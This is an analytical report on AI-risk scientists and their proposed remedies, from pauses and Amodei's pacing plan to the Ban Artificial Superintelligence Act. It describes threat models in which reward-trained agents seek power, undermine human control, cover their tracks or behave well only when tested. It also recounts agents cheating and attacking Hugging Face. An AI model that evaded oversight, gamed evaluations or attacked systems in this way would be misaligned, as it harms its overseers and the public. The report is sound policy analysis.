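# What scientists who warn of AI catastrophe ask governments to do, and whether their disagreement costs them authority

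## Who the warning scientists are and what they agree on

Some of the researchers who developed modern artificial intelligence (AI) warn that more capable versions could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over what happens on Earth. Many of them have said so publicly since the spring of 2023, and by November 2026 at least one was preparing to tell a group of government leaders in person.

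Scientists who warn of AI catastrophe propose different ways to prevent it. Some ask for a pause in development, and some for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others prefer limits on computing power, international red lines, licences for developers, liability when a system does harm, or AI of a different design that pursues no goals of its own. A government that believes the warning still has to choose between these proposals. This report calls the shared claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe the diagnosis, and a specific policy or technical change proposed to prevent it a remedy.

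### The people

Geoffrey Hinton, emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal did foundational work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI models. They shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has turned his research towards safety and leads the science at LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI that is trustworthy by design. "I should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier," he said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun rejects their view of the risks.

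Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The physicists Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, lead the Future of Life Institute. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of the names under that letter, includes Tegmark as the institute's president.

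The others come from the small field of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares is its president. Together they wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a chatbot's answers to train it. He led alignment research (work on making AI do what its makers intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee.

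Two of the best-known Chinese scientists giving these warnings work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, is dean of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. Their support matters in a way that another American scientist's would not, because several of the proposed remedies would need China's agreement.

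### One sentence in May 2023

On 30 May 2023 Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word text signed by several hundred people. The signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and class that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the centre wanted to show them how many others shared that concern.

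Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Hendrycks, Zhang and Christiano all signed the AI extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the other signatories the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The centre checked each signature by email or personal contact. No leader of Meta signed, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign either.

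The Statement describes a danger but proposes no remedy, which is probably a large part of why so many people signed it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published a letter asking for a six-month moratorium on the next generation of systems, and many leading figures had not signed. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the Statement, which, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed, hardly has more nuance, but which did not call for him to stop anything. A researcher who wanted every large training run halted and an executive who was planning one could both sign it without being inconsistent. Some newspapers suspected the executives of seeking publicity, or regulation that would suit them.

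Hendrycks went slightly further in the press release. He called for guardrails, new institutions and cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war, but he did not say which rule those institutions should apply.

### The argument behind the warning

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, set out the reasoning in two steps. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each gain in capability speeds up the next. He thinks that if diminishing returns and shortages of computing power do not stop this loop, six months of it could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. The second step is that developers train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to collect as much reward as they can. Such an agent might learn to seek power, undermine human control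 and cover its tracks, because doing so raises its score. Together, the two steps would produce systems that are far more capable and harder to correct, at a time when mistakes would do the most harm.

Bengio explains the training problem by comparing AI to drivers who are rewarded for arriving early. They will slow down only where there are speed detectors, and clever ones may hack the detectors. He told CBS News that AI already does the equivalent of slowing down for detectors, since a model that recognises a test behaves well during it.

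Both men point to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in computer security cheated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bengio now expects serious trouble earlier than he did before the incident. It is evidence mainly for the second step, because agents broke rules in pursuit of a score, but it cannot show that self-improvement will run away. Christiano himself called the damage from such events "very small-scale harms" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio chairs, found that current systems were not capable of causing a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), so the diagnosis is a forecast about systems that do not exist yet.

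### How likely they think it is

Researchers often express the forecast as "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. These estimates are hard to compare because each person uses a different event, period or condition.

| Who and when | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | Most humans die | Within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
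| Bengio, July 2023 | A catastrophic outcome | None given | About 20% |
| Hendrycks, 2023 | "p(doom)", undefined | None given | Over 80% |
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | Within thirty years | 10–20% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's | Near-certain |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
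| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within one year; within three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers build as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |

The older figures for Christiano, Bengio and Hendrycks appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Bengio derived his figure from two estimates. He gave even odds that AI would reach human level within a decade, and somewhat more than even odds that it would then act against humanity on a large scale, either on its own or because people used it that way.

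In June 2024 Hinton said that his own reasoning put the risk above 50 percent, and that he lowered his estimate to 10 to 20 percent after allowing for what other people thought. The book's site quotes only the higher number. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10 percent within a decade seemed reasonable. That estimate is too rough to support much calculation, and Hinton has called all such figures gut feeling. If the risk stayed constant from one decade to the next, though, it would add up to about 27 percent over thirty years, somewhat above his 2024 range.

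Christiano's autumn figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things. In his lecture of 9 November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, but declined to put a number on it. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would have as little effect as one person trying to stop the US military. His coin-flip estimate applies only to a world that builds AI by the fastest and easiest route, and he expects the real world to be more careful. His 15 percent from September averages over what people may actually do, so the two figures are compatible. He had also become more worried in between. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió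 de un riesgo alto* (2026), he raised his estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating from one half to about two thirds, based on data he called low-confidence. A third figure, "1 in 3", circulated after a podcast that month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). It is the host's summary of the chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year, not the chance that it would try to.

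Yudkowsky and Soares make the strongest claim of the group, though it too is conditional. They hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die, but they do not think anyone has to build it. They therefore dislike p(doom) as a measure, because two people can give the same high figure for different reasons. One may believe the world cannot prevent the disaster, while the other believes it could but will not. On the If Anyone Builds It site, they add that a 5 percent chance of killing everybody would be more than enough to justify shutting the field down. They also deny that Yudkowsky is 99.999 percent sure, a figure Hinton had attributed to him.

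Researchers outside this group are less worried, but many are still concerned. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers from two leading AI conferences, 48 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more. In a 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within a century was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 14.4 percent, because a minority gave high estimates. LeCun considers such an outcome far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

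The numbers therefore don't establish how large the danger is. But although the warning scientists' estimates differ widely, each puts the risk well above what people accept elsewhere. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes what happened when the wider public encountered these figures that September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and the company's head of alignment science backed his warning. People inside a laboratory may say 10 percent to mean that they are deeply uncertain, while most other people compare it with the risk they would accept before boarding a plane.

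### Norm entrepreneurs and epistemic communities

Political scientists have two concepts for people in this position. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, studied how states come to accept new standards of proper conduct, which they call norms. A norm entrepreneur is a person or group that tries to persuade states to accept such a standard. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss businessman behind the Red Cross, who persuaded governments to treat wounded soldiers and medical staff as neutral. They divide the life of a norm into three stages:

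1. In the stage of emergence, the entrepreneurs frame an issue, find an organisation to work through and win over a first set of states, which mostly have domestic reasons to agree.
2. Once enough states have joined, a tipping point sets off a cascade. Further states now follow under international pressure and out of concern for their standing, even where nobody at home demanded it.
3. With internalisation, officials and professions take the norm for granted and hardly debate it.

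A norm against dangerous AI development would still be in the first stage. Hinton acted as a norm entrepreneur in November 2026, when he called Christiano's forecast terrifying and said he would repeat it to a group of government leaders that Friday (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). But a norm is a standard of conduct, so the leaders would also need to hear what states should do or refrain from doing, which the diagnosis alone does not include.

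The other concept, the epistemic community, concerns expertise. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and therefore which policies would help, tests for deciding what counts as valid knowledge, and a policy aim.

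The warning scientists fit the first feature well, since all of them want humanity to survive and stay in charge. They fit the second in part, because they largely agree on how the catastrophe would come about but much less on what would avert it. It is doubtful that they have the third, settled tests of validity, because their estimates range from 4 percent to near-certainty, although part of that spread comes from differences in the periods and conditions the estimates cover.

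The dispute over remedies bears on the fourth feature, a common policy aim. If that aim can be as general as "prevent an AI catastrophe", the Statement supplies one. If it must be a rule that the members jointly ask governments to adopt, they have none, and on a strict reading of Haas they are eminent people with a shared fear rather than an epistemic community. Haas's concept allows for cases between these two. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied it to the American experts behind nuclear arms control, who were several factions with common ground against their rivals. How much common ground the AI scientists have depends on what each remedy would require.

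### Four questions for every remedy

The proposals come in different vocabularies, and two that sound alike can have quite different effects. The same four questions make them comparable.

- What does it restrain? A rule can apply to all training above a certain size, to one kind of system, to particular uses, or only to harm that has already happened.
- At what stage does it apply? It can take effect before training, during training, before release or after an accident. On Christiano's account the dangerous acceleration could take place inside a company, before any product reaches the public, and a check at release would then come too late.
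- Who enforces it? The candidates are the developer itself, a national regulator, the courts and an international body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal authority to halt a release, and readers of Christiano's statement immediately asked him whether it would be a meaningful check in practice.
- What would lift it? The restriction may end on a date, after a scientific finding, with public consent, or never.

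In a CBS interview, Bengio called for companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. He sees the problem as the computing power now going into training the next generation, and he wants democratic governments to act. He said people should discuss the right way to slow down and the regulation it would need, but he made no specific proposal for either. He also did not say when a developer that agreed to stop could start again.

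## Pausing or slowing frontier development

The best-known request for a pause is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Unlike Bengio's request, it specified a length. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Research on less powerful systems could continue. During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would check, and help policymakers set up regulators.

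Bengio, Russell and Tegmark signed, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the institute eventually counted more than 30,000 signatures. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not agree to a pause. Musk announced his own new AI company, xAI, that July, before the six months were over. The signatories did not say how to measure a system's power, so a developer could not have told in advance whether a particular training run fell under the pause. Altman's complaint about missing nuance touched on this practical weakness.

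Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In an essay for Time on 29 March 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense that it does not kill everyone, could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies.

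In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signatories had also wanted time for auditors and regulators, whose work did not have to wait for better models. Three years later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies complained that the tools for slowing down still did not exist.

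### The employees' letter

Those employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Their only request was that the US government back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier". The frontier means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

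The 1,200 or so signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). None of them was asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later.

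In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the letter as the most important in years and explained why so many people could sign it. The letter separated preparing for a slowdown from carrying one out, so employees could sign without believing it was already time to intervene. It also referred to pacing, where earlier campaigners had written of a pause or a shutdown, and did not spell out the threat of extinction. The *Statement on AI Risk* had similarly attracted a wide range of signatures by leaving out the remedy. The employees went one step further and named something for a government to build.

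OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the idea of pacing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started the laboratory Thinking Machines, added a comment to his signature asking laboratories to voluntarily start designing mechanisms for pacing before the government became involved (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, AI workers were urging their executives to pause until proper safeguards existed, according to six people who spoke to The Irish Times (*'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

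### Amodei's plan

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because he had seen in the Hugging Face incident what a group of agents with the wrong aims would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

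He says explicitly that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, with desks, badges and company laptops, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).
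2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The US government might have to exempt them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, and take the difficulty of verifying it seriously.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right (Financial Express, *'We must slow the pace'*, 2026). Altman had already told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

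The sequel came on 30 November, when Anthropic had just become a listed company. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned from what companies might agree to what a law should contain. He named five principles, which Common Dreams (2026) described in more detail:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent testing and auditing, with government authority to block a model that is unsafe;
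- evaluators embedded in each company;
- a speed limit that prevents full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing in the strict sense, which means safety thresholds that a company has to meet before it may advance its models further.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. A company that has trained a frontier model substantially more capable than earlier ones would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka da "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, which relayed a report from The Hill, Amodei suggests an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an authority could extend it considerably.

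Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment that it may lengthen. It also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to January. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, reported that Amodei said the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. His account partly answers a question he had raised earlier about what a developer would do with a delay.

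### How much time each buys

Amodei hopes that slowing down could give "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he doesn't say what rate of progress would achieve this. To compare the options in a simple model, suppose that capability doubles every four months, so after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/4) times today's level. Suppose also that a pause lasts six months, as in the 2023 letter, and that development then resumes at its old speed. Finally, suppose that pacing halves the speed, so capability doubles every eight months.

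| Months from now | No slowdown | Six-month pause | Pacing at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 22.6 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 64 | 22.6 | 8 |

If nobody slows down, developers reach eight times today's capability in 12 months. With a six-month pause they take 18 months, and with pacing at half speed they take 24. The pause delays every later level by the same six months. Pacing doubles the wait for each level, so one that was three months away comes three months late, and one that was two years away comes two years late. The pause therefore delays the dangerous level longer if that level is less than six months away. If it is further away, pacing delays it longer, as long as the slowdown lasts. An indefinite halt of the kind Yudkowsky wants delays it for as long as governments can maintain the halt.

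The model assumes that capability is a single quantity with a constant growth rate, that every developer complies, and that nobody catches up afterwards. The last assumption is doubtful for a pause, because developers who spend six months buying chips and refining their methods could progress faster than before once they resume, and so make up part of the lost time. If AI keeps accelerating AI research, the doubling time will shrink and every date in the table will come sooner.

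Amodei's figures imply a much sharper slowdown than his tone suggests. If the critical level is a swarm that seizes the internet, and it is six to twelve months away, delaying it by a year would mean slowing progress to between a third and a half of its present speed, and delaying it by two years would mean slowing it to between a fifth and a third.

The waiting period alone probably could not do that. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it. If that is right, a complete ban on AI assistance would slow the company to roughly half its present speed. The waiting period removes only the newest model for two or three months, and staff can keep working with the older ones. Most of the slowdown would have to come from the fifth principle, the safety thresholds, and how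 much those slow development depends on where a regulator sets them.

### Too short a wait

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast". He thinks that under Amodei's plan, progress could still accelerate dramatically and the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes on AI risk, was harsher about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver needs to stop the car. After reading the sequel, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes, which he considers optimistic, that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models between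 the takeoff of self-improvement and the dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

The proposed law looks better by the same count. Six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to between a year and a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei hopes for, but only if each wait delays the next generation by its full length. The waiting period also matters more as progress gets faster. If AI could design its own successor in a week, a 60-day wait would slow development a lot, but at today's pace it changes little. The wait would therefore mainly limit future acceleration, while its critics want development to go slower than it does now. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who is now chief scientist at the nonprofit Resolution, had made a similar point about the companies in September, summing up their version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot" in The Standard's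 *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*.

Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants such a law, or that it would work. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of the essay, but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models, except where catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, and the next bill will test that promise. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which are dangerous.

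### Calls to stop

Two recent campaigns call for Häggström's preferred remedy, stopping frontier development. One is aimed at the people who build the models and the other at the US Congress.

In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter to the staff of AI companies published on 8 October 2026, Bengio addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he grants that company insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. Still, he asks his readers to consider whether they want to be part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards disaster. He thinks safety teams do not slow the AI race enough, since their work can conflict with the main goal of releasing the next model. He told CBS News that even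 these teams contribute to the danger in some ways.

Resignations could slow a company down if the people who leave are hard to replace. They could also make the company less careful, because those most worried about safety are the most likely to leave. Bengio answers that safety researchers can do more elsewhere, and he mentions his own organisation, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He is therefore also recruiting for LawZero, though that does not make him wrong.

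The other campaign began in the first week of December. A group called Irreplaceable is spending a seven-figure sum to argue for a halt to all frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, sees the pause as a way to give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws. A poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, though that figure doesn't show how many of them would support a complete halt.

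Irreplaceable models its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. But the freeze campaigners asked the United States and the Soviet Union to jointly stop building nuclear weapons, so neither would have fallen behind. Congress can bind only developers within American reach, which excludes a laboratory in Beijing.

### If rivals carry on

That gap is the main objection to any pause. In the sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely.

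The argument from competition supports the first reason. If a careful developer stops, a less careful one will build the same technology at about the same time. People apply this reasoning to individuals, companies and countries. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic in September, described colleagues who fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they resign. Executives fear falling behind other companies, and two people told The Irish Times that the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down together. American officials and executives worry about competition from China.

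Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the AI race "is not a law of nature: it is the product of choices", and that AI companies make those choices. The companies had claimed that they would slow down if they could. "They can," Bengio said, but he warned that nobody should count on it. He called for binding rules, including licences and compulsory insurance.

Recent events support his view for short pauses. Anthropic delayed its next training run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. Earlier in the year, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of a model. Both companies stayed at the frontier. But these interruptions lasted only weeks, and two of the three involved finished models rather than training, so they are weak evidence that a company could stop training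 for a year on its own.

The race results from choices, but that does not mean anyone will choose to leave it. Each company may choose sensibly, given what it expects the others to do, and the result may still be one they would all rather avoid. Bengio's letter gives an example from 1946, when governments also had a choice. The United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because, by his account, neither side would leave the race first.

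But competition is an argument only against stopping alone, not against a halt that binds every serious competitor. This makes Amodei's position weaker than it looks, because his own third step requires an understanding with China and some way to verify it. Governments that can verify a speed limit can probably also verify a halt, which may even be easier to check. Without verification, pacing fails for the same reason as a pause, though more slowly.

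Amodei replies that a country six months ahead can slow down and lose up to six months before its rival catches up. He wants to protect the American lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explained. This makes a moderate slowdown feasible without China's consent, but the United States can delay development only by the length of its lead, even if the safety work requires more time.

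Bengio's second argument is that no country or company is prepared to build self-improving AI safely. He therefore rejects the claim that America must build it before China, and each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. It matters little who builds the system first if they would lose control of it. This argument is persuasive to someone who mainly fears loss of control, but less so to someone who expects the systems to stay obedient and fears what an authoritarian government would order them to do.

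The two men therefore disagree more about Amodei's third reason, that developers can build AI safely, than about the race. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, but he would stop only if he came to believe that building it safely was impossible. Bengio considers any risk of catastrophe unacceptable, and wants developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before they train it. The conditional ban on superintelligence that he and many others endorsed in October 2025 is based on the same idea, that development should wait until someone shows it can be safe.

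## Prohibiting superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute proposed this conditional ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence of 30 words. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public gives its strong support, or "buy-in". Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, this prohibition would have no end date and would let developers keep training stronger models as long as none is a superintelligence.

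Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. Other early signatories were Prince Harry, two evangelical leaders, the Pope's adviser on AI and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

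Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatories when the statement launched. There were 32,214 when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates. Since anyone could sign, the total is better evidence of popularity than of agreement among scientists. Some people signed despite reservations. Nate Soares, for example, would have written a different text but did not want to quarrel over small differences.

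The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. According to Hardin, 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Axios reported that the same 64 percent wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI, a much broader demand. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, which would include people who want only ordinary regulation. The poll probably shows majority support for something like the statement, but its sponsor had an interest in the result.

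### How people read the sentence

Russell said in the announcement that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think could cause human extinction. In the same announcement, Tegmark said experts "want to ban it". The Center for AI Safety called the proposal a moratorium.

The signatories also disagreed about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Bengio described what scientists must find out "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he leaves open the possibility of building it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called it completely unnecessary. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, agreed and added that creating it would be immoral.

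Drug approval gives Russell's reading some support. Companies may not sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective, and nobody calls that a ban on new drugs. Hinton has supported both a ban and approval of this kind. But a drug company has to convince only a regulator, whereas the statement requires agreement across a whole field, which no developer can produce by itself. The demand for public buy-in fits Russell's reading even less well, because the prohibition would stay in place if most people did not want superintelligence, even if scientists were satisfied that it was safe.

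In practice, the difference between Russell's safety requirement and Tegmark's ban depends on how long it takes to satisfy the scientists. If it takes thirty years, the two have the same effect for those thirty years. A signatory who expects it to take five years has agreed to a much milder measure than one who expects it to take thirty.

The conditions also drew criticism from outside. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, told the statement's defenders that he would have kept quiet if it had said nobody should ever build superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that Ball objected to the requirement to prove safety first because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he had imagined that the drafters included the conditions as a concession to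 people like Ball.

The prohibition may be circular, because if researchers can learn whether a superintelligence is safe only by building one, they can never meet the condition for lifting the ban. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most things. Experiments on weaker systems could provide some of the evidence. Supporters of the ban can add that if those experiments teach too little, nobody should build a superintelligence to learn more.

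Politicians soon used the statement for their own purposes. That March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft bill as one of the reasons for a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Five months earlier, Russell had denied that the statement was a moratorium.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. In the announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. They argued that none of the companies had taken meaningful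 steps to keep that promise, so Congress should hold them to it.

The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that advanced AI means systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that figure, so the pause would cover systems well below today's frontier. The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules.

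After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, lists three further tasks for the department. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that is built despite the ban. The last task may be impossible, because the sponsors' definition of superintelligence includes any system capable of disempowering humanity, and officials could hardly rely on being able to destroy one. The ban therefore has to work before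 such a system exists.

Individuals who break or try to circumvent the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business.

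| | Superintelligence statement | The Act's ban | The Act's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
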